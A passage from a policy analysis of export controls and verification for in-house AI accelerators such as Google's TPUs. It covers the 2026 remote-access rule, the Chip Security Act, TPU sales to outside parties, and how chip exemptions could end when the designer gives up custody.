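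Under those conditions, Baker argues, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those countries have already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments might object to revealing where their data centers are, for example, but almost all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear inspections if the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centers.

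This optimism depends on preparations that are far from complete. Baker's plan needs secure ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, at a price governments would accept. Baker wrote in 2023, and by Ansari's ratings the necessary chip mechanisms were still immature in 2026. Baker also acknowledges that governments would probably pay less for AI verification than for nuclear verification, at least while they considered AI a lower priority.

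Ansari accepts several of the parallels between chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, and come from supply chains with few producers. But the IAEA can inspect countries only with their consent and has no power of its own to force them to comply. Ansari cites Haydn Belfield, who supports an IAEA for AI but acknowledges that building one could take years or decades.

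Other researchers are more skeptical. Ansari reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computers everywhere, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. This objection is stronger against a worldwide registry of small computers than against an account of Google's TPUs, which are in large data centers under one owner. It would become more relevant to TPUs if developers learned to train frontier models on small groups of chips in many places. Ansari also cites Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and concluded that none was a perfect model.

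Baker recommends starting with a limited system that has the legal power to expand. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected only research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. For in-house accelerators, a regulator could begin with serial numbers and annual accounts, which need no new hardware, and add checks on use as those checks become reliable.

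A government might wait for a failure before it strengthens the system. The IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol six years after inspectors discovered Iraq's program, and each country then had to decide whether to accept it. In six years, a company like Google could replace much of its accelerator fleet.

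## In-house accelerators placed or rented abroad

A US regulator can send auditors to a TPU data center in Iowa and take Google to court if it turns them away. The regulator can also give Google orders for a data center in Singapore, but the building and its staff are subject to Singapore's law too. A company's custody of its chips therefore gives its home government less assurance abroad, especially if someone else controls the building.

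### Who holds the chips

Google could serve a foreign customer from its data centers in the United States, its own data center abroad, or TPUs in a local partner's building abroad. Google owns the chips in all three cases, but in a partner's building it has only administrative control of them, not custody.

| Where the chips are | Who controls the building | Who runs the machines | What a host government could do | What an intruder could do |
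|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's site in the United States | Google | Google | No foreign government controls the site | Rent chips under a false name, or break in over the network |
| Google's site abroad | Google, through local staff | Google | Seize the site, or give secret orders to local staff | The same, or get past Google's guards |
| A partner's site abroad | The partner | Google, over the network | The same, but it could act through the partner without involving Google's staff | The same, or remove or tamper with chips with the help of the partner's staff |

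When the chips stay in the United States, the main risk is that the customer will use them for something export law is meant to prevent.

If a host government openly seized Google's own site abroad, Google would stop sending work and software updates to the machines. The host might struggle to use them, because Google signs the firmware and probably far fewer engineers know how to run TPUs than Nvidia GPUs. A government that wanted the models or customer data on the machines would do better to order local employees to let its officials in and keep quiet about it.

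When Google places its accelerators in a partner's building, it and the US government have to trust another company. The partner provides the guards and electricity, and perhaps the technicians who replace broken boards. Google would notice if a server dropped off its network, but it might have to take the partner's word that the board had failed and been scrapped. Those technicians would also have the physical access that voltage glitching requires.

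### A license that depends on the customer

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips could apparently still rent them abroad. According to a 2026 analysis in the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because companies there built data centers to serve Chinese customers.

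The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, responded with a rule called Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors (RIN 0694-AK50). BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before BIS had considered public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

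The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings. These companies, called covered customers here, are headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, or have an ultimate parent that is. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is therefore a covered customer.

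Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability. BIS decides each application individually.

The rule requires exporters and data centers to find out who is using the computing power. It puts this obligation on operators and does not require any new function in the chip. It also applies after the chips have arrived. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a license. The data center has to apply for the license even if it had no part in importing the chips.

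If Google installed 400 Ironwood chips in Singapore for European customers and later rented them all to a Chinese company, Google would need a license, even though a location check would show that the chips had not moved. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for foreign data centers that American companies run.

TSMC makes Ironwood chips, so a TPU bound for Singapore might never pass through the United States. The rule may still cover it, because BIS has kept a worldwide provision that extends US export controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. A second analysis in the National Law Review (2026) adds that a chip covered by this provision remains covered after being built into a foreign-made server.

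The rule restricts exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover the use of a TPU that stays in an American data center. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of TPUs in Iowa without triggering the rule, though other sanctions might still apply to that company. The proposed customer-identification rule would have required Google to verify the customer's identity, but it never took effect.

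### Who has to check the customer

Exporters must collect information on how the foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If the data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a violation until the exporter resolves the doubt. WilmerHale adds that an exporter may also have to check whether a permitted customer is training or providing AI models for a covered company.

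When Nvidia supplies a Malaysian data center, both Nvidia and the center's operator have a reason to check the center's customers. When Google sends TPUs to its own data center abroad, it is both the exporter and the operator. Google already has the customer records, which makes the check easier, but no second company could refuse to supply the chips if the check raised concerns.

The rule excludes computing power that a data center provides only for a commercial recommender system, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese online store could rent TPUs to choose which products to show each shopper, but not to write the product descriptions.

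The same TPU could run recommendation or text generation, so the exclusion relies on somebody checking how the customer uses it. The operator can restrict use by contract and watch for unusual activity, but it normally cannot read the customer's code. A classifier built into the chip would have to distinguish recommendation from text generation, which is a different task from spotting a large training run. Meta's own chips probably do a lot of recommendation work, but Meta gains little from the exclusion because it runs them for itself and is not a covered customer.

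Data centers that already served covered customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license if they want to keep serving those customers.

### How few chips reach the threshold

The number of chips that reach the threshold is

chips = 12,000,000 / TPP per chip

For Ironwood this is 12,000,000 / 36,912, or about 325.1 chips. A customer with 325 chips has access to 11,996,400 TPP, and one more raises the total to 12,033,312. The figures for Nvidia's chips below come from the first National Law Review analysis.

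| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (Google) | 36,912 | 326 |
| Trainium3 (Amazon) | About 20,100 | About 600 |
| Maia 200 (Microsoft) | About 40,000 | About 300 |
| MTIA 400 (Meta) | 72,000 | 167 |
| H100 (Nvidia) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 (Nvidia) | 54,000 | 223 |

The new threshold is equivalent to about 326 Ironwood chips, or 3.5% of a full pod. It is also equivalent to about 758 H100s, which need only about 1 MW at 1.3 kW each. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 MW. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has now formally withdrawn, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new threshold.

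The threshold is also low compared with the computing power required to train a frontier model. At 34% of peak speed, 326 Ironwood chips would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and more than 12 years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a frontier model with the chips they rent, including companies that only want to run an existing one.

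TPP measures capacity, not work done. Under the rule as written, a customer who rents 326 Ironwood chips for an hour exceeds the threshold, but one who rents 300 for a year does not, despite getting about 8,000 times as many chip-hours. A regulator interested in training would also want to count operations. But a capacity limit is easier for an operator like Google to apply, because it can check capacity before renting out the chips.

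Splitting the chips among customers or sites may not keep the total under the threshold. The threshold applies to the total access that covered customers receive, so ten Chinese startups with 33 Ironwood chips each would together exceed it. It also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. If Google's sites in Singapore and Finland were linked this way, 200 chips in one and 150 in the other would count together as 12.9 million TPP.

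Cloud companies connect their data centers to move work between them, so a large part of Google's foreign network might count as one data center. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest. To do this, Google would have to know where each covered customer's jobs were running, which its scheduling software already records.

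### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers diversion more likely in these countries and can add others to the list.

A supplier doesn't need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Google could therefore ship TPUs to its own data center in Malaysia without first applying for a license. But if it then gave covered customers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP there, it would need a license under the other part of the rule.

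The reports must name the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, and any additional end users. They also give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these figures to keep a running total of the chips American companies have sent to each country. In nuclear accounting terms, the reports record receipts but do not include a physical count or a record of scrapped chips. Because they give quantities instead of serial numbers, they would not help an inspector identify a particular missing TPU.

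The exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters, which is a weaker test than custody. According to the second National Law Review analysis, it applies if either the "ultimate consignee" (the final recipient of the shipment) or the end user is American. If Google owned TPUs in a Malaysian partner's building, it might qualify as the end user even though the partner received the chips and controlled access to the room. BIS would learn about the shipment from the monthly reports, but not whether the partner's guards were reliable.

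If BIS is concerned about a site, it can notify a company individually that the company needs a license for particular items, people or destinations because of the risk that covered customers will gain access.

### Doubts about the government's authority

Courts may not uphold every part of the rule. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends no product, software or technology to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and finds it unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

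Shipping a TPU from the United States to Singapore is plainly an export. It is harder to argue that Google transfers a TPU when the chip stays in the same rack and only the customer changes, yet that argument matters most for an operator that never gives up its chips.

BIS also claims that some of the rentals were already illegal. In its view, a 2023 rule required a license whenever a covered company remotely used more than 50% of a data center's computing power. Under this reading, a foreign site with 400 Ironwood chips would need a license to rent 210 of them to a Chinese company, even though 210 chips are below the new threshold. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center deployments contestable. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

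Congress could give the controls a firmer legal basis. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House has added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Unless Congress acts or a court upholds the rule, supporters of operator obligations should not assume it is permanent.

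### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act addresses whether exported chips are still where they should be. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

The original bill would have required exporters to outfit their chips with location verification within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from July 2025, allowed a year and made a larger change. It required only that a "chip security mechanism" secure the chip, and it defined this broadly enough to include physical checks and company certifications. The draft named three mechanisms:

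- periodic audits or inventories at the site;
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of them;
- location checks that time replies to a trusted landmark server.

The Commerce Department could accept other mechanisms. The second mechanism is close to the conditional exemption for in-house accelerators. If the department accepted it, Google could install TPUs in its own data center in Singapore and certify that they were all there, and the chips would not need a location feature.

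Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defense bill. This version would also exempt chips in the United States from the requirements. It would not direct the Commerce Department to require off-switches, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. So even for exported chips, the act does not require the built-in circuits that researchers have proposed.

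Accounts of whether chipmakers can carry out location checks conflict. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The disagreement matters less to Google if it can use certification instead.

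The act would take effect slowly. The June version gives the department 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them, so if the president signed the act at the end of 2026, exporters might have no new duties until the end of 2027. Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passed.

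Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could borrow chips to pass the count. The department could fix this in its regulations.

The government does not plan to spend much on enforcement. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would finish the regulations, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. The estimate does not mention inspecting foreign data centers, which suggests that exporters or outside auditors would have to do most of the checking.

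### What happened to certification and the marketing exclusion

Some form of certification remained after the committee vote in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office includes "legal attestations" among the possible mechanisms in the committee's text, and Newsroom America still listed company attestations in November.

In July 2025, the clause required the company to certify its control and operation of the chips. By the June 2026 amendment, it also included their repair and disposal, which are obvious opportunities to remove a chip unnoticed. However, it covered repair only "to the extent" that the American company did or directly supervised the work. If a partner's technicians repaired the boards unsupervised, Google might not have to certify those repairs.

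The amendment also let the department accept attestations from other companies it considered reliable. A trusted partner abroad might therefore be able to attest to the count, but the American company would still have to certify that it had continuous control itself.

In a second provision, the July 2025 draft excluded chips "not marketed" for AI data centers from the security mechanisms it directed the department to require. This wording may have been meant for gaming GPUs, but it could also describe an accelerator that its designer never offers for sale. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August, kept both this wording and the certification clause.

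Meta would have had the best claim to the exclusion, because it neither sells nor rents out its MTIA chips. Google's claim would have been weaker. It advertised TPUs to cloud customers for training and inference even before it agreed to deliver them to customers' own data centers, and a court might have decided that this counted as marketing.

By June 2026, the exclusion covered only chips "not designed or marketed" for AI data centers. This most naturally means that a chip is excluded only if it is neither designed nor marketed for them, and MTIA, Maia, Trainium and the TPU are all designed for data centers. The new wording therefore removes the possible loophole for chips never offered for sale. Huizenga made the change between August 2025 and June 2026, so the March committee text could have had either version.

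Neither provision is certain to become law yet. The Korea Times reported that the Senate's version of the defense bill included the Chip Security Act. On December 4, 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that congressional leaders had cleared the act for the final bill with "minimal changes". The leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the bill. A small change to the definition of a security mechanism could determine whether certification is enough.

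### Whether these duties are enough abroad

The new rule does more about barred customers than a location check could, because it requires Google to find out who owns its customers. The most useful improvement against this threat would be to extend the customer checks to data centers in the United States.

Google wants to keep its chips, so certification should also be enough to guard against ordinary theft at its own sites abroad, if someone tests the certification. The June amendment requires the company to "verifiably" certify its control but does not define the evidence. Serial numbers and short-notice checks of a random sample could provide that evidence.

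A location feature would be more useful in a partner's building. If a dishonest partner in Kuala Lumpur moved a rack of TPUs to China but kept it connected to Google's network through a private line, Google's software might show the rack working as usual. A location check would expose the move, because a rack that used to answer a local server within 2 milliseconds would need at least 13 from the Chinese mainland.

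A thief would more likely disconnect the chips and use them elsewhere. The location checks would then fail, and Google and the regulator would know that something was wrong but not where the chips had gone. Google would probably notice the missing servers anyway. The checks would help the regulator more, because it would no longer depend on Google or the partner to report the loss. Under the June amendment, however, the final regulations "may include" a duty to report failed checks, whereas the March committee text that Rehman quotes required them to include one.

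Location checks would also miss a short move. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond could come from either side. Someone still has to visit the building to confirm that the chips are in the right room.

No location feature would stop a host government from seizing a data center. The chips could stay in the same building and keep answering location checks correctly while the government used them. An expiring license would be more effective, but the June amendment would not direct the department to require one, and a host country might not want machines on its territory that the US government could switch off. Google's best protection is to keep its most valuable models and firmware keys in countries it trusts.

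Host governments can also obstruct the checks. A country with strict data laws might forbid Google to send customer records to BIS. The June amendment requires the Commerce Department to explain how its regulations would work in such countries and to be flexible where necessary. Location checks are less likely to conflict with these laws because a signed reply need not contain information about customers or their work. But a government that wanted to hide something could block the signal.

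The amendment would let the department require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The department could accept certification for Google's own sites in low-risk countries, but require location checks and short-notice audits in partners' buildings. The requirements would then reflect who has custody of the accelerators more closely than the five-country rule does, because that rule's exclusion depends on where the recipient is headquartered.

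Neither measure limits what Google itself trains abroad. The remote-access rule counts only the computing power that covered customers receive, and the Chip Security Act concerns diversion. Google could train its largest model in Singapore without reaching the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A law meant to oversee such training would have to apply to Google's clusters wherever they were. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would also need Singapore's permission to visit the site, and Singapore might not have signed.

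## In-house accelerators sold to others, and exemptions that end on sale

In 2026 Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers. One TPU can now be in Google's custody while an identical one is in a building Google does not control. Any exemption for in-house accelerators therefore has to specify when it ends, and what happens to a chip that Google did not design to meet the rules for chips that are sold.

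### How TPUs left Google's data centers

Google launched its first TPU in 2015 for its own use and began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. The rented chips stayed in place, so Google kept custody of them. In October 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, was still telling investors in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) about expanding TPUs in its own data centers. Two months later, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of racks of Ironwood TPUs from Broadcom, which already supplied TPUs to Google.

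On April 29, 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that Google would deliver TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers", according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). He mentioned AI laboratories and capital markets firms, and called some of the deals direct sales. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) reports that Alphabet's finance chief said in July that deliveries had begun by the end of June, and that she expected the vast majority of the revenue in 2027. AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, reports that TPU systems were by then contributing meaningfully to Google's cloud growth and that Google was building up an inventory to sell.

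Google has also found partners to offer its TPUs. In May, the investment company Blackstone announced a joint venture with Google, now called Crux AI, that plans to rent out 500 MW of TPU capacity in 2027. In October, Oracle announced that its cloud would offer TPUs from 2027.

Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes Meta as close to renting 375 MW of TPUs from Crux AI, reportedly for five years. Meta was also negotiating a separate contract with Google Cloud, but had signed neither deal by early December.

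In 2027, Google could sell more TPU computing power to others than its entire TPU fleet had at the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley expects it to sell 3.2 GW of TPU systems that year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google says a full Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 MW, so 3.2 GW would run about 320 pods, or 2.9 million chips. That is nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 4 million in the 2025 fleet. This estimate is rough because it relies on one analyst's forecast and many of the chips will be newer than Ironwood.

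Executives at the cloud companies Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave told The Information soon after the April announcement that they had no plans to adopt TPUs in the near future. Nebius's chief revenue officer said 99% of the demand he saw was for Nvidia's GPUs. All three companies depend on Nvidia as a supplier and investor, so they are not neutral, but their refusal has kept the number of TPU resellers small. This helps limit diversion, because smuggled Nvidia chips seem to have passed mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies.

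Jander (2026) writes in *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* that Amazon "seems to be heading in the same direction" as Google. The large Trainium commitments Jander describes, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are for chips in Amazon's own cloud. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA are closer to the "never sold" case, since both companies install the chips for their own services. However, Infobae reports that Meta is considering a cloud business that would rent out its spare capacity. If that included MTIA chips, Meta would be renting them to outside customers, as Google began doing with TPUs in 2018.

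### What each arrangement does to custody

A deal can transfer physical control of a chip without administrative control, or the reverse. The table shows how each of the main arrangements affects the seven duties described earlier: registering clusters, reporting training runs, identifying customers, keeping logs, securing sites, admitting auditors and stopping service.

| Arrangement | Who controls the chips | Duties Google can no longer perform alone |
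|---|---|---|
| Rental through Google Cloud | Google | None, though it may need the customer's help to describe a training run |
| Lease, with Google's staff running TPUs in the customer's building | Google runs the machines and the customer controls the building | Securing the site and admitting auditors |
| Joint venture | The venture, with software and services from Google | Probably all seven, though Google may be able to interrupt service by withholding its software |
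| Sale to a customer | The customer or its data center company | All seven |
| Resale or disposal | The next owner, whom Google may not know | All seven, and the regulator may not know who should perform them |

The duties can pass to the new operator if the law covers that operator. But a threshold that applies to Google may be too high to apply to its customers. A single Ironwood pod, for example, is below the size at which Executive Order 14110 required registration. If Google had sold one pod to each of ten trading firms, none of them would have had to register.

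Google would keep the most control by leasing the machines and keeping its own staff on site. The staff could keep the scheduling logs, notice a missing rack and shut the machines down. The customer would still control entry to the building, so Google would need a contractual right to bring in an auditor. Oracle's arrangement might be similar. Oracle will provide the power, cooling and data center networking, but it did not specify in its announcement who will own or administer the TPUs.

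Google has influence over Crux AI but does not have custody of its chips. Google supplies the chips, software and services, and a former Google executive runs the company. But Blackstone is the majority owner, according to Jander. Faisal (2026) reports in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* that Crux AI wants to borrow up to $29 billion to buy TPUs, with the chips and its customer contracts as security. If Crux AI could not repay, its lenders might take possession of the chips or make it sell them.

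Customer checks also involve more companies. If Meta rented TPUs from Google's partner Crux AI and then rented out its spare capacity, Google would need information from both Crux AI and Meta to identify the final user.

Anthropic's purchases divide control among even more parties. In June 2026, the investment companies Apollo and Blackstone financed a $35 billion expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity at sites run by the cloud company Fluidstack, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold these assets, buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (2026), relaying Bloomberg, adds that an Apollo subsidiary provided the vehicle's equity and effectively owns it. Google designs the chips, Broadcom supplies them, the vehicle owns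 them, Fluidstack houses them and Anthropic uses them.

Under the contract, the vehicle will resell the chips to repay the lenders if Anthropic misses its lease payments for a certain time. Broadcom has promised to cover any shortfall on most of the debt, so it would want a high price. A regulator would want to know who the buyer was, but might have only weeks to find out. In October, banks and Blackstone agreed to provide another $63 billion through a similar vehicle, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

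Every accelerator eventually leaves service, including those that Google never sells. Alphabet generally assumes a useful life of six years for its servers, according to AlphaSense, so it may replace many of today's Ironwood chips around 2031. If performance per watt keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, a new chip will then do about 17 times as much work for the same electricity. An old pod would be a poor purchase for a company that can buy new chips, but not for one that export law bars from buying them. A full pod's combined TPP of about 340 million does not decline with age, and it is 28 times the level at which the remote-access rule requires a license.

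While Google was the only company running TPUs, nobody else had much use for a retired one. Sales to other companies are now creating a group of potential second-hand buyers with suitable buildings and trained staff. Google can keep its old chips off that market by destroying them, with an auditor checking the serial numbers. If it sells them intact, the rule should treat the sale like any other.

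### How far a diverted pod would depend on Google

A stolen TPU is harder to use than a stolen Nvidia GPU, which runs in an ordinary server. A thief would lack Google's firmware keys and engineers who know TPUs, and would have to supply the dedicated network and liquid cooling that a pod needs. The few customers who ask Nebius about TPUs are often former Google employees, according to The Information.

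Google is working to remove some of these obstacles because they also deter legitimate customers. TPUs can now run programs written with PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models. In October 2026, Google open-sourced TorchTPU, the software that connects the two, according to ServerNews' *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (2026). Developers can move a model from GPUs to TPUs without rewriting its code. This greatly reduces what a thief's programmers would have to learn, though it does not give the thief the firmware keys or a working pod network.

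The network protects large systems more than small ones. Google assembles Ironwood pods from racks of 64 chips, and six racks would have a combined TPP of about 14 million, above the licensing threshold. A thief who took six complete racks with their cables would have that much computing power without rebuilding a full pod of 9,216 chips. To train a frontier model, the thief would need many more racks and the optical equipment that joins them. Google also offers a network called Virgo that can connect a million accelerators across several sites (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), but someone with stolen chips would be very unlikely to get it from Google.

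Withholding support is a limited barrier to misuse. Google could stop sending updates and spare parts to a customer that broke the rules. The machines would become less secure and gradually fail, but the installed software might keep working for years. A capital markets firm that buys TPUs for its own building may also insist that they work without a connection to Google. TPUs that work offline would also be more useful to a thief.

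Dependence on Google would therefore probably stop an ordinary smuggler from using a pod well and delay a state. It cannot replace a governance feature, because a state could hire people with the right experience and Google has commercial reasons to make TPUs easier to run.

### An exemption that lasts as long as custody

A location check adds little to a TPU in Google's own building, as supporters of operator obligations argue. But supporters of built-in features are right that a chip can outlast the arrangements that made it safe. The conditional exemption could address both points by requiring the features only when custody ends. Designers would also have a reason to keep control of their chips, because a careless transfer would end the exemption.

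This reasoning applies mainly to diversion. Keeping its chips in-house does not make Google's reports about its own training more honest, and it would not reassure China under a treaty. The exemption should therefore cover only features that protect against diversion. Google would still have to register clusters, report training runs and admit auditors, and a treaty could require a meter even in chips that Google kept.

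Ownership would be a poor test of custody. Google can own TPUs in a partner's building, and an investment vehicle can own TPUs that never leave Google's. A better test would look at control. The designer, or a subsidiary it fully controls, would have to show that:

- it decides who can enter the rooms where the chips are;
- it controls the administrator accounts and the firmware;
- it repairs, moves and scraps the chips itself, or directly supervises the work;
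- it can match each chip to a serial number and a location when an auditor asks;
- no lender or landlord can take the chips without giving the regulator notice.

TPUs that Google rents out from its own data centers would pass the test if Google's records were good enough. Crux AI's TPUs would fail because Google does not fully control the company. Anthropic's TPUs at Fluidstack's sites would also fail, as would TPUs in a partner's building, even if Google's staff ran them. The test resembles the certification option in drafts of the Chip Security Act, but it would also apply to domestic sites.

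A chip would lose its exemption when the designer sold it, moved it to a building someone else controlled, or gave up administrative control of it. It would also lose the exemption if a lender repossessed it, a government seized it, or someone stole it. A change in the data center's ownership would end the exemption too, even if the chips stayed in their racks. Renting a chip out over the network would not end it, because the chip stays where it is and customer checks address the risk.

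Repairs need separate treatment because Google would otherwise break the rule whenever it returned a faulty board to a supplier. The regulator could, for example, let a chip leave for up to 60 days if Google recorded its serial number and inspected it on return. If the chip did not come back, Google would have to report it as lost.

For a planned transfer, the designer should notify the regulator when it signs the contract and again at least 90 days before delivery. The second notice would list the serial numbers, the destination, the new owner and operator, and any lender with a claim on the chips. After a seizure or theft, the designer could have five days from discovery to report it, the same period that START allowed for reporting changes to missile stocks.

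A regulator might catch a designer that failed to give notice, because a sale produces invoices, shipping records and revenue. Alphabet already tells investors when TPU systems contribute to its results. An auditor could compare the revenue with the notices. A joint venture or lease might appear differently in the accounts, so the auditor would also have to read the contracts.

On delivery, each chip should have a working identity key that an outside body has certified, a location check that the regulator can run, and attestation that its firmware is current. The buyer would get full use of a rack only after the location check had confirmed that its chips were at the declared address. The regulator could add a tamper-resistant meter once a reliable one existed. Requiring one now would amount to banning sales, since nobody has built a reliable one.

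The buyer would take over the operator's duties on the same day, whatever the size of its cluster. This would close the gap created when Google divides a large fleet among many small customers. The seller's only remaining duty could be to stop updates and support if the regulator found that the chips had gone to a barred user.

The rule would also have to address existing chips. If it covered only chips made after a certain date, Google, which is already building an inventory, could sell an exempt stockpile for years. The date of transfer is therefore a better trigger than the date of manufacture. Chips that customers received before the rule took effect could keep working without new features, but their owners would have to register them within, say, six months and meet the requirements before reselling them.

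A large buyer such as Meta might guard its TPUs as well as Google does. But if the exemption passed to Meta with the chips, it would be hard to justify denying it to Nvidia GPUs in the same building.

### When a sale is faster than a redesign

Companies can agree to sell a chip much faster than they can redesign it. Alphabet's backlog of signed contracts already included TPU hardware at the end of March 2026, and deliveries began within the next three months. Google had been preparing since at least the fall of 2025, when The Information first reported its plan. But Google had already designed Ironwood by then, and no one could add circuits to the chip once customers wanted to buy it.

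If a government required an on-chip meter at the start of 2027, the first chips with the meter would appear between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, based on the development times Ansari cites. A chip made without the meter just before then could stay in service for six years, until 2034 or perhaps as late as 2037, and its owner could sell it at any time in that period.

New generations do not solve this by themselves, because a designer settles a chip's main features long before launch. Google introduces a generation about every year, but work on several overlaps. In April 2026, Broadcom agreed to develop and supply Google's future chips through 2031, according to CNA. A rule that took effect now could influence the later chips in that agreement more easily than those close to production.

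There are five main ways to deal with a chip that is exempt today and on sale tomorrow.

Designers could put dormant features in every chip and activate them only when custody ended. This offers the best protection for future generations, because the circuits would be there whatever happened to the chip. It also suits a company that sells part of a generation and keeps the rest. Including the feature makes commercial sense if

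p × G > c

where *p* is the chance that the designer will sell the chip, *G* is the extra profit from selling it instead of keeping it, and *c* is the cost of the feature per chip. If the feature costs $60 and a sale brings in an extra $3,000, it is worth including when the chance of a sale is above 2%. These figures are illustrative and leave out the fixed cost of the design work, which could be large. But with Google expecting most of its TPU revenue from existing agreements in 2027, its own value for *p* is clearly well above 2%. Meta's for MTIA may not be.

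Google could instead make a separate version for sale. According to Infobae, it already offers several versions of its eighth-generation TPU, including the 8tx, which protects confidential data during processing. Making a separate version for sale would require Google to predict how many chips it would sell, and the ordinary version would still be unable to comply if Google later sold it or a lender seized it. Dormant features avoid that problem, but a meter or lock that has never operated may contain undiscovered faults, and an attacker might learn to activate it. The regulator should test a sample from each generation while the designer still has the chips.

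Firmware updates are the quickest remedy for chips that already exist. If a TPU has a protected private key, an update could add location checks and attestation between the signing of a contract and delivery, without new circuits. The protection would be weaker after the sale, because the new owner would have the physical access needed for attacks such as voltage glitching. It might be good enough against a smuggler who wanted working machines quickly, but not for a license or a meter meant to constrain a state.

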